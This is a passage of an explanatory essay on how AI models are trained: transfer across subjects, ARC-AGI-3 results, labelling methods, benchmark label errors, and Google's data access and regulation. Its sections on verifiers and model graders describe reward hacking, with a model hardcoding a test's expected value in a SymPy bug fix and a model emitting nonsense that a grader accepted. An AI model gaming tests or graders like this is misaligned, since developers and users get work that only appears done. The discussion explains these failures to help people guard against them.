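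The data needed also depends on the subject. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that a model improved considerably at mathematics, programming and science when it practised other subjects. It improved little at logic, simulation and work with tables unless it practised them directly. The researchers think pre-training had already taught the model a great deal about the first three subjects, and that practice at almost anything helped to bring this knowledge out. Even in those three, the gains from practising other subjects were mostly on easier tests.

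*When Domains Interact* (2026) complicates this explanation. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time and found that mathematics and science were the most vulnerable to interference from other training, while puzzles and logic held up fairly well. The two results are compatible if subjects that feature heavily in pre-training are more sensitive to later training, whether it helps or harms performance.

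Overall, these experiments support Reed's view that narrow practice produces mostly narrow skill. They are weaker evidence about the laboratories' strategy of training much larger models on many kinds of task at once. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* found that training on all its subjects together worked at least as well as training on one. Hu and colleagues saw no sign that gains generalized more widely in larger models, but the largest they examined had 32 billion parameters.

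### Learning unfamiliar games

A test of general learning has to use tasks that the model hasn't practised. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designed for this purpose. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player gets no instructions and has to work out how the game responds and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one different from existing games and from the others in the set.

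The foundation says people can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. Successful attempts typically took about 8 minutes. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a fairly good human player on a first attempt. The scoring rule divides the person's number of actions by the model's and squares the result, so a model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the person would score about 63%.

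In March 2026, the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves, and the standard one also lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions, Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and wrote down the mechanics of each game as compact logical rules.

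The choice of harness makes it hard to compare Astra with earlier models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news stories, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although that model had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the reasoning and condensing the session had already tripled its models' scores in July. Evidently, some of the early failures occurred because the model forgot what it had already worked out.

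The low scores in March had seemed to support the first half of the claim. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that current models could automate a field only if their training covered it well and it offered exact feedback on what was correct. It also said that machines able to adapt very efficiently to new things were still far off. Six months later, Astra could learn unfamiliar games in about as few actions as people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who called this a meaningful step change in how efficiently a model learns new environments. The foundation still declined to call Astra AGI.

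Part of the improvement could have come from preparation for this kind of test. Models seem to have had such preparation for the two earlier versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which the player infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, until few of the test's hidden puzzles are really new to the model. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to colours as the ARC puzzles do, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

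ARC-AGI-3 is therefore designed to make this harder. Only 25 of its 135 games are public, and the private ones are more difficult and mostly work in different ways. An early trial suggests that narrow preparation gives only limited help on other games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a further game the model scored 0% with or without it.

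Training on thousands of invented games, by contrast, could teach a model how to approach such games in general. The foundation's rules aim to discount this kind of preparation, but the foundation tests models through their public interfaces and can't inspect what they trained on. Astra's score therefore can't rule out that it was trained this way.

If a model had to train on thousands of similar games before it could learn new ones quickly, its score would fit the view that someone must choose the right data, although the developer would have had to choose a type of task rather than every individual skill. Without any targeted preparation, the score would be much stronger evidence that broad training can produce a general learner. In either case, the games are short, give immediate feedback and let the player restart a level, so they can't show how much data a model would need to learn a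 job with slow feedback.

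## How labels are made, and where labelling fails

In ARC-AGI-3, the software immediately shows players whether they have completed a level, and it counts their actions. Most work has no built-in score, so a developer who wants to train a model on it must first decide what counts as doing it well. Developers can ask people to compare answers, pay experts to write answers or rubrics, write programs that check the work, or have another model grade it.

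### Choosing the better answer

People can often recognise good work that they couldn't produce themselves. OpenAI relied on this when it turned GPT-3, a pre-trained model, into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how about 40 contractors supplied the labels. OpenAI chose them with a test of how well they spotted harmful answers and understood what different groups of people would prefer. The training had three steps:

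1. Labellers wrote answers to some of about 13,000 prompts (requests from users or from the labellers themselves), and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. For each of 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers from the model. A second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers that labellers preferred.
3. The first model practised on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. Reinforcement learning adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1.

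The reward model, r, learns from pairs of answers. If a labeller preferred answer y_w to answer y_l for the prompt x, training lowers this loss:

loss(θ) = −(1/C) × E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

Here θ stands for the reward model's parameters and E for an average over the labelled data. C is the number of pairs in a ranking, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a labeller would prefer the first answer. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, that probability is 0.73 and the penalty for the pair is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the penalty is 1.31.

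The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. If every pair were equally hard and the labellers made mistakes independently, each of them would be picking the better answer about 84% of the time. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers who had supplied their training data and 69.6% of those made by other labellers, so they were about as good at predicting a labeller's choice as another labeller was.

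These imperfect labels had a large effect. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, a public collection of language tasks, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to that version 78% of the time. One reason was that public collections favoured tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The test prompts also came from those customers, which gave InstructGPT an advantage. Even so, the result supports the first half of the claim, because a fairly small set of well-chosen examples beat a much larger set of less relevant ones.

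Labellers who compare answers only have to recognise the better one, but they may rely on a shortcut that the model learns to exploit. In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers picked the best of four summaries. The researchers' own choices matched the labellers' 46% of the time, against 25% by chance. The trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the original text. Labellers liked these summaries, perhaps because copied sentences are easy to check for accuracy.

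### Expert answers and rubrics

Comparisons don't help if the labeller can't tell which answer is better. Most people couldn't judge between two opinions on a point of tax law, so the developer needs a tax lawyer. The lawyer can write an example of a good answer, but a single example doesn't show which parts matter. A rubric lists those parts separately.

For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give 10 points for advising the user to call an ambulance and 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and take away 8 for suggesting that the user wait until morning. An answer that did all three would earn 5 of the 13 available points. If the rubric had no penalty for suggesting a wait, the same answer would get full marks despite the dangerous advice. The expert who writes a rubric must therefore know what a good answer contains and how a bad one is likely to go wrong.

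OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical advice, uses rubrics of this kind. For 5,000 conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, and the language model GPT-4.1 decided which of them each answer met. When OpenAI compared some of these decisions with physicians' own, GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 for agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing earns about 0.5. Doctors themselves often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion that other doctors had written, and in five of seven subject areas the model agreed with the physicians better than the average physician did.

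Experts are not much more consistent when they judge a whole piece of work. For GDPval, another OpenAI test from 2025, professionals compared documents such as legal briefs and engineering plans without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Two experts agreed about 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with the experts about 66% of the time. OpenAI's contractors had agreed about as often on everyday requests, although the two projects measured agreement differently.

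### Programs that check the work

A verifier can check answers without relying on anyone's opinion, but someone has to know the right answer in advance or know how to recognise one. The mathematicians who wrote the problems for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, chose questions with exact answers. According to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), each answer is a whole number or another mathematical object that a program can compare with the stored solution. The mathematicians also made sure that a guess had less than a 1% chance of being right.

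DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, showed in January 2025 how much a model could learn from verifiers. It trained R1-Zero, a precursor of its reasoning model R1, without written examples or human preferences. A program rewarded the model for correct final answers to mathematics problems, code that passed tests, and use of the required format. The model's score on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%.

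To learn from a score, a model needs to know whether the score was good for that particular problem. InstructGPT's developers trained an additional network to estimate what score to expect. DeepSeek used a simpler method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same problem and training compares them with each other. If G attempts earn the rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

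A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Training makes every token in an attempt with a positive advantage more likely and every token in an attempt with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go. If all the attempts pass, or all of them fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. A developer therefore has to find problems that the model solves some of the time.

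Models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, according to *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025). A proof consists of its reasoning, so a verifier would have to check every step. A program can do this for any proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The remaining risk is that someone has stated the problem wrongly. Epoch AI assembled 68 problems in Lean, taking 50 from a Google project and having AI translate the other 18. It cautioned that its staff were not Lean experts and that the translations might contain errors.

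### One environment from start to finish

The task of fixing a bug in SymPy, a free algebra library, shows how these pieces fit together. One of SymPy's functions solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p), which means finding a number x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. A user reported that the function missed a solution when a was a multiple of p. The report's example was x⁵ = 289 (mod 17). Since 289 is 17 × 17, it leaves no remainder, so x = 0 is a solution. The bug is one of 500 real programming problems in the test SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) discusses it. The environment below is an illustration that uses the same bug.

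The developer starts with the faulty code and the user's report, then writes two sets of tests. One set fails on the faulty code and should pass after a correct repair. Here, it checks that the function returns 0 for the example in the report. The other set checks that everything that worked before still works. An attempt scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The model is given the report and the code, but not the tests.

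Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and 4 of them pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The GRPO formula gives each of the 4 successful attempts an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the 12 failures about −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the 4 successful attempts more likely.

One of the 4, though, only added a line that returns 0 whenever `a` is 289, the number in the report, without repairing anything. It passes the same tests as the real repairs, so training reinforces it just as strongly. If this trick is easier to produce than a repair, it could become more common with each round.

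A developer who reads the successful attempts will notice the trick and can write better tests, which pick a random prime p and a random multiple of it each time. The trick now fails, so 3 of the 16 attempts pass. Their advantage rises to about +2.08, and the trick's falls to −0.48. The model may then find another shortcut, such as trying every possible x. That works for small numbers but is far too slow for large ones, so the developer adds a very large prime and a time limit.

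The final verifier is only a few lines long, but whoever wrote it had to know enough number theory to state a condition that every correct answer meets, and enough about models to anticipate how they might pass without doing the work. For most professional work, nobody can write such a complete condition.

### Models as graders

Developers often use a model to grade work that no program can check, which saves expert time. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes a method in which several models judge each proof and people audit the results, cutting annotation effort more than twelvefold. But developers still have to know whether the grader is right. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* found that a grader's performance depended considerably on the wording of its instructions. Reinforcement learning made the graders less sensitive to wording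 and better at judging proofs, but no better at picking solutions with correct final answers. The paper concludes that current models often reward style or correct procedure instead of valid mathematics.

Training makes such weaknesses worse because the model under training is rewarded for finding them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared graders as a model trained on mathematics, using GPT-4o as an independent check on 1,000 questions at each stage. After about 450 rounds of training, the scores from one specially trained grader diverged from GPT-4o's, and by the end the model's real performance had fallen steeply. The model had learned to produce stray brackets or long runs of nonsense, which the grader accepted. A simple program that compared answers by fixed rules did not have this weakness, although such programs reject some correct answers written in an unexpected form. A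 model grader without the special training also stayed reliable throughout, so the extra training seems to have created the weakness.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets out three requirements for a usable verifier. It must accept only what is true, use far fewer resources than producing the work, and remain accurate when a model is trained to fool it. The paper argues that only formal domains, such as proofs, running programs and games, currently have verifiers that meet all three, and that human raters and model graders become inaccurate when a model is trained hard enough against them.

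The paper also calculates how much an unreliable grader costs when a developer generates N attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. If the attempts vary in quality along a normal curve, the expected gain over an average attempt is

gain = ρ × E[max_N]

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's scores and true quality, and E[max_N] is how far the best of N attempts typically lies above the average, in standard deviations. For 4,096 attempts this is about 3.6. A perfect grader would achieve all of it, while a grader with a correlation of 0.5 would achieve about 1.8. In this simple model, a poor grader wastes half the benefit but never makes the choice worse than average. Real training can do worse. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that when they trained a model against a fixed reward model, its scores continued to rise after its true quality had peaked and begun to fall.

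Developers can make a grader stricter by requiring repeated readings to agree. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if its grader finds the proof correct in all eight separate readings. If each reading had a 50% chance of missing a subtle error, eight independent readings would all miss it only 0.4% of the time. But the same rule also rejects more correct proofs. If each reading wrongly rejected a correct proof 5% of the time, eight independent readings would accept only about two-thirds of the correct ones. The readings come from the same model, so they probably make some of the same mistakes, which would make both effects smaller than these figures suggest.

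Models can also write the verifiers, which would remove much of the specialist work in the SymPy example. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate checking program for each theorem. The researchers found testing the programs directly slow and largely subjective, so one of them instead judged 177 answers by hand and agreed with the programs on 97.7%. Only 2.0% of the answers the programs accepted were wrong, and the researchers found no sign that the model had learned to cheat. These results are encouraging, but counterexamples are unusually easy to check, and the person who judged the answers was on the team that built the system.

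### How often careful labels are wrong

Three audits in 2026 found far more errors than expected in tests that experts had already checked. The tests were made to measure models rather than train them, but developers label test and training data in much the same way. The published tests have probably had more scrutiny, since outsiders never see most training tasks.

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an older collection. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI re-examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function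 called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't specify. For example, the tests for the SymPy problem covered three bugs, but its description mentioned only one.

OpenAI looked only at problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole collection. But the 82 faulty problems it found mean that at least 16% of all 500 are faulty, while Epoch AI had earlier estimated only 5% to 10%. Such tests can also reward memory instead of programming skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that were almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, it recalled a required name from the release notes for a later version of the software.

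The errors in FrontierMath were harder to find. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from a second review of a random sample that about 1 in 20 had errors. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Every model's score went up after the corrections, although the rankings stayed similar.

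The first estimate was therefore too low by a factor of about eight, unless the two reviews counted errors differently. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days, so the reviewers may not have been able to work through each one fully. Models that could solve the problems helped to find mistakes that experts had missed. This should make future checking easier, but it also suggests that labels for the hardest tasks are least reliable when a developer first needs them.

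The third audit found errors in the opposite direction. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three software projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 pieces of code from AI models. The maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, didn't know who had written the code. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of those. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI code that had passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

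The models had only one attempt and, unlike human programmers, couldn't respond to comments. The newest was Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 2025. METR doesn't claim that models are unable to satisfy maintainers, but the study shows that "passes the tests" and "good enough to use" are different labels. The same set of tests can also be both too strict and too lenient. METR found only 1 problem in 27 where the tests rejected acceptable code, far fewer than OpenAI's audit would suggest. However, METR's sample was small, and OpenAI deliberately looked at the problems that models failed most.

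After its first audit, OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks were also broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 faulty tasks, and human engineers identified 249. The engineers said the main fault in 9.4% of tasks was that the tests were so weak an incomplete solution could pass, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

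Tests that reject correct solutions at random slow a model's training because they hide some of its successes, but they don't push it towards any particular mistake. Weak tests are more dangerous because a model can find the gap and exploit it repeatedly, as in the SymPy example. If AI reviewers are worst at noticing weak tests, developers can't yet leave the checking to them.

### Work that resists labelling

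Slow results, as in Patel's example of building a business, make poor labels even for a developer willing to wait, because they also depend on luck. Suppose a way of running a company raises its chance of surviving for ten years from 50% to 55%. To detect that difference by ordinary statistical standards, someone would have to spend ten years following about 1,600 companies that used the method and 1,600 that didn't.

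An alternative is to use a label that is available sooner, such as this quarter's profit or an expert's opinion of the plan. The label's usefulness depends on how well it predicts the eventual result, and Reed doubts that a system could check this for a task it doesn't yet understand.

Expert disagreement is a separate problem, and adding labellers solves only part of it. If each labeller picks the better answer 84% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three would be right about 93% of the time and a majority of five about 97%. ImageNet used repeated votes to remove this kind of error. But if labellers want different things, a vote only shows which preference is more common. More labelling could not have settled whether helpfulness should come before truthfulness and harmlessness, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose for their contractors. They asked them to put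 helpfulness first during training, then truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

A finer scale can sometimes reduce disagreement. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, but rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable. Much of their disagreement was therefore about finishing touches. A progress score might be a better training signal for this work than a yes-or-no label, although it would reward unfinished code.

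Tacit judgement is hard to label because the expert can't fully explain it. An experienced editor may know that a chapter is in the wrong place without being able to write a rule that would apply to the next book. Comparisons help because the editor can choose between two versions without giving a reason, and a reward model can learn from many such choices. This works only if the quality is visible in the finished work. When a research director chooses one experiment over another, the two proposals may look equally good, and the director's reasons may depend on years of watching similar experiments fail. Other directors can give their opinions, but they can't compare the results of the two experiments because only one was run.

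### Who knows how to label

A company can know how to label some kinds of task but not others, whereas the claim treats this knowledge as a single thing that a company either has or lacks. For games, formal proofs and calculations with a known answer, the knowledge is largely public. Anyone can use Lean, and DeepSeek published the method behind R1. Each task still needs careful work, and the audits show that even OpenAI and Epoch AI, with many experts to help them, often got it wrong. Software belongs only partly with games, proofs and calculations, because tests can establish that a program works but not that a maintainer would want it.

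For much professional work, developers can buy the knowledge they need. Doctors and lawyers know what a good medical answer or legal brief looks like, and any laboratory that can pay them can ask for answers, comparisons or rubrics. A larger budget buys more opinions and more checking, which removes random mistakes but doesn't make experts agree. A model trained on their labels therefore reflects whichever standard the developer chose. The scarce skill inside the laboratory is turning expert knowledge into a score that a model can't easily cheat. That skill doesn't obviously depend on size, since Mechanize, a small company, builds tasks scored this way.

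Nobody yet knows how to make reliable labels for decisions whose results take years, or for judgement that leaves no visible trace in the work. A giant company has no known method that a small one lacks, though it may observe more outcomes, which would help where the results eventually appear in its own records. If human-level skill at such work requires direct labels, the second half of the claim overstates what Google could do, because no firm of any size can currently supply them. But people learn this kind of work without a score for every decision, so a better learner might need far fewer labels.

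## The case that only a giant could do it: what Google holds

People who think only a giant could build a general intelligence often start with the data its users produce. Someone types a question into Google, opens the first result, returns after four seconds, then opens the third and stays there. Google now has a record of which page served that person better, without having paid anyone to compare them. It collects such records all day, from people with almost every kind of job and problem.

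The argument has grown stronger as developers have come closer to using up public text. If Reed is right that companies can get the missing data only by putting AI to work throughout the economy, Google has an advantage because its products are already in use there. It owns its search engine, YouTube, Gmail, Google Docs, the Chrome browser and the Android operating system, and it has scanned a large library of books. It can add a model to any of these products and see how people respond, and it has the money and computers to learn from the results. A smaller company might match one of these holdings, but probably not all.

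Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said in January 2026, "Most data wins in AI." PPC Land (2026) reports that he meant this as a complaint about Google. For the case to work, Google must be free to train on the data it holds and must gain from doing so. How free it is and how much it gains vary a good deal from one holding to the next.

### What Google may train on

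Googlebot, the program that copies web pages for Google's search engine, also collects them for AI training, according to Cloudflare's review of internet traffic in 2025. A site's owner can ask Google not to train Gemini, Google's main family of models, on the site's pages by naming "Google-Extended" in robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may take.

That request had a large exception, which emerged in May 2025 during the US government's monopoly case against Google. According to Futurism's *Permission Planted*, Eli Collins of Google DeepMind confirmed in court that the search division could train Gemini on pages whose owners had opted out, as long as the result was for use in search. Google has since narrowed the exception. Its help page for site owners, *Search generative AI control*, now describes Google-Extended as a way to also limit training of the models that write AI answers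 in Search.

The court also saw a Google document from August 2024, in which removing what publishers had withheld halved a body of text from 160 billion tokens to 80 billion, according to Deccan Herald's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out*. The 160 billion figure probably covers one particular collection. Futurism takes it to be all the training data Google had collected, but that is very unlikely, since DeepSeek and Alibaba have each trained models on more than 30 trillion tokens.

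The same document listed search "sessions data", the record of what a person does while searching, as something that could augment Google's AI models. Google therefore considered this use, but the document doesn't show that it went ahead. Google does train other systems on its users' behaviour. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes the court's description of clicks, hovering and quick returns to the results page as the raw material for improving search. The Justice Department's trial slides also cite testimony about models in Google's advertising auctions, under a heading that says they learn from user data.

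A reward model could in principle learn from clicks, because a click resembles a labeller's choice between two answers. But people click on what looks promising before they have read it, and they tend to start at the top of the list. A page can also hold someone's attention even if it is wrong. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product for ChatGPT, testified that click and query data would help his company build its search feature. He said of the language model, "we need no help with that". This admission is fairly credible because OpenAI stood to gain if the court made Google share such data widely, although few executives would tell a court that their main product lacked anything.

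The document's list of data Google was considering also included YouTube. Google confirmed in June 2025 that it does train models on a subset of YouTube's videos, and said it honours its agreements with creators and media companies.

YouTube is a smaller source of text than it seems. The company has long said that people upload about 500 hours of video a minute, or roughly 260 million hours a year. Continuous speech produces about 12,000 tokens an hour, so if every upload were nonstop talking, a year of transcripts would contain about 3 trillion tokens, or roughly 1% of Epoch AI's central estimate for the stock of public text. The real figure must be much lower, since many videos contain music, games or silence.

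The pictures support the case for Google more strongly, because they show things people rarely write down, such as how a plumber holds a pipe while fitting a joint. They could help with the coverage problem Reed describes, though they have the same weaknesses as the workplace recordings Davidson proposes. If learning methods improve, YouTube is probably the holding a rival would find hardest to replace.

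Google has also scanned about 40 million books. A US appeals court ruled in 2015 that it could do this to make them searchable and to show short extracts. The court did not decide whether Google could train a language model on them, and Google doesn't publish a list of the books Gemini was trained on. At 100,000 words each, 40 million books would contain about 5 trillion tokens. Editors have checked most of this text, so it may be more useful per token than the average web page, but it would not greatly increase the total amount of training data.

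Gmail and Google Docs contain something closer to the missing records of work, including drafts, corrections, and the replies that followed. Google has promised not to train on most of this. It tells businesses that pay for its office software that it won't use their data to train models for use outside that software without their permission. In November 2025 it denied that it trains Gemini on the contents of people's Gmail. Google can train on conversations with the Gemini app unless the user turns this off, but OpenAI has a similar arrangement for ChatGPT.

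The records that would help most with office work are therefore largely ones Google has said it won't use. It could rewrite its terms, but it might then lose the customers who produce the records.

### How much more of the web Google reaches

Cloudflare can measure part of Google's advantage because it handles traffic for millions of websites and sees which crawlers fetch which pages. In October and November 2025, it examined successful page requests from the leading AI crawlers. Googlebot reached 11.6% of the unique pages in the sample, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Report*. That is about 3.2 times the 3.6% reached by GPTBot, which gathers training data for OpenAI.

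A second sample, from 1 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, showed a much smaller gap. In a submission to Britain's competition regulator, Cloudflare (2026) reported that Googlebot had seen 1.76 times as many unique addresses as GPTBot and 1.70 times as many as Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Palmieri and Hufnagel, in *Google's AI advantage*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, put Googlebot's share of the sampled addresses at roughly 8%, which implies about 4.5% for GPTBot. The day they published it, Prince still said publicly that Google saw 3.2 times as much of the web as OpenAI, which matches the older sample.

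If the two samples are comparable, Googlebot's share fell by nearly a third and GPTBot's rose by about a quarter. A larger pool of addresses could have lowered every crawler's share, but that alone would not change the ratio between them. The ratio more likely changed because crawlers work in bursts. In its review of the year, Cloudflare called GPTBot's activity "quite volatile", and Googlebot's share of requests for web pages ranged from under 2.5% to 11%. Two months of crawling is therefore a short period from which to estimate a lasting advantage. The samples may also have counted slightly different things, since Search Engine Journal describes the first as requests for HTML, the code of a web page, and Cloudflare describes the second only as unique addresses.

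Neither sample measures how useful the pages are for training. A shop's website can have thousands of addresses that show the same products in a different order, and developers throw away most web text before training. A crawler's recent activity is also a poor guide to the archive behind it. In the second sample, Googlebot saw about 714 times as many addresses as CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl, but Common Crawl has been saving pages for many years, and open collections such as FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC draw on its archive.

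Cloudflare has a commercial interest in these figures. It sells tools that block AI crawlers, and in July 2025 it launched a service that lets sites charge crawlers for access. Those tools also affect its measurements, because they make crawlers from Google's rivals less likely to reach pages on Cloudflare's network than on the web as a whole.

Even if every page were equally useful, the ratios would imply a limited lead. Under the 20-token rule, 1.76 times as much text would be enough for about 3.1 times as much computing power, and 3.2 times as much text would be enough for about 10 times. Epoch AI reports that the computing power used in training runs grows fivefold each year. At that rate, Google would run short of text about eight months later than OpenAI if the ratio is 1.76, and about a year and a half later if it is 3.2.

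### Why sites found it hard to refuse

Google sends visitors to websites in return for the pages it crawls. Cloudflare measures how many pages a company's crawlers request for each visitor its services send back. In 2025, Google's ratio ranged from about 3 to 30, OpenAI's reached 3,700, and Anthropic's was between about 25,000 and 100,000 in the second half of the year. A newspaper can block Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, and lose almost no readers, but blocking Googlebot removes it from the search engine that handles about 90% of searches in the UK.

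Among customers of Cloudflare's blocking tool between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many sites blocked crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot as blocked Googlebot and Microsoft's Bingbot. *UK Regulator Staunches Google's AI Content Grab* (Radsch, 2026) calls the result "compelled consent". OpenAI and Anthropic run separate crawlers for search and for training, so a site can block one and admit the other. Googlebot does both, so a site owner who wants Google's search traffic has to let it in and then rely on Google to respect the site's settings.

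Until 2026, a site could use Google-Extended to refuse training, but it couldn't keep its text out of AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results, without also damaging its ordinary listing. Search Engine Journal's *What opting out of Google's AI search features means now* and Google's help page describe the choices below, where "grounding" means looking up pages while answering and basing the answer on them.

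| Setting | What the site withholds | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| noindex | Its entire presence in Google Search | Nothing in Search |
| nosnippet | Its text in AI Overviews and in ordinary results | A link without an extract |
| Google-Extended | Training of Gemini and of the models behind Search's AI answers, and grounding in the Gemini app | Ordinary results, and grounding of AI answers in Search |
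| Search generative AI control, new in 2026 | Links and grounding in Search's AI answers | Ordinary results and training |

The newest setting followed pressure from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British regulator Cloudflare had written to. On 3 June 2026, the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* ordered Google to let sites keep pages collected by its search crawler out of both the training and the grounding of its generative AI. Google may not lower a site's ranking in ordinary search results for refusing, or get around the refusal by acquiring the same pages elsewhere.

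Most of the order came into force on 3 December 2026. Google had already opened the new setting to sites worldwide on 31 August, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). On 1 December it began showing site owners how many clicks they receive from AI answers, which it had previously counted together with ordinary search traffic, as the Turkish newspaper Takvim explains in *Google yayıncıların emeğini yapay zeka özetlerinde kullanıyor*. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let sites withhold individual pages from grounding in Search.

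The order does little about text Google has already used for training. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which gives the regulator's reasons, says Google need not remove a site's text from models trained on it before the site opted out. Google may also use open datasets that contain the text, on the grounds that anyone can use them. The order applies only to AI output shown to people in the UK, although a company that trains one model for the whole world may find it simpler to respect opt-outs everywhere.

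Cloudflare had asked the CMA to make Google split Googlebot into separate crawlers, so that a site could block the one it didn't want. The CMA instead chose settings that Google operates, and will check compliance through regular reports. It also declined to separate training from grounding outside Search, so a site that wants the Gemini app to cite it can't stop Google from training Gemini on its content. Google had argued that publishers with two separate settings would accept the traffic but refuse the training that made the product possible.

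Few publishers seem to have used their new freedom to opt out so far. One told Digiday in November that "everyone is holding off" until the click figures arrived (*As publishers await click data, Google's AI visibility push complicates the opt-out*). Ahrefs, a company that studies search traffic, found that the top result gets 58% fewer clicks when an AI summary appears, according to Takvim. But opting out doesn't remove the summary, because Google can write it from other sites. A site that opts out may lose the clicks anyway, along with its link in the summary. The CMA has told Parliament that it could bring in further measures, including work on payment for content, if publishers still don't get a fair exchange.

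### Orders to share search data

American and European authorities have focused on a different part of Google's advantage, the data it gathered while it dominated the market. They want rival search engines to have some of that data.

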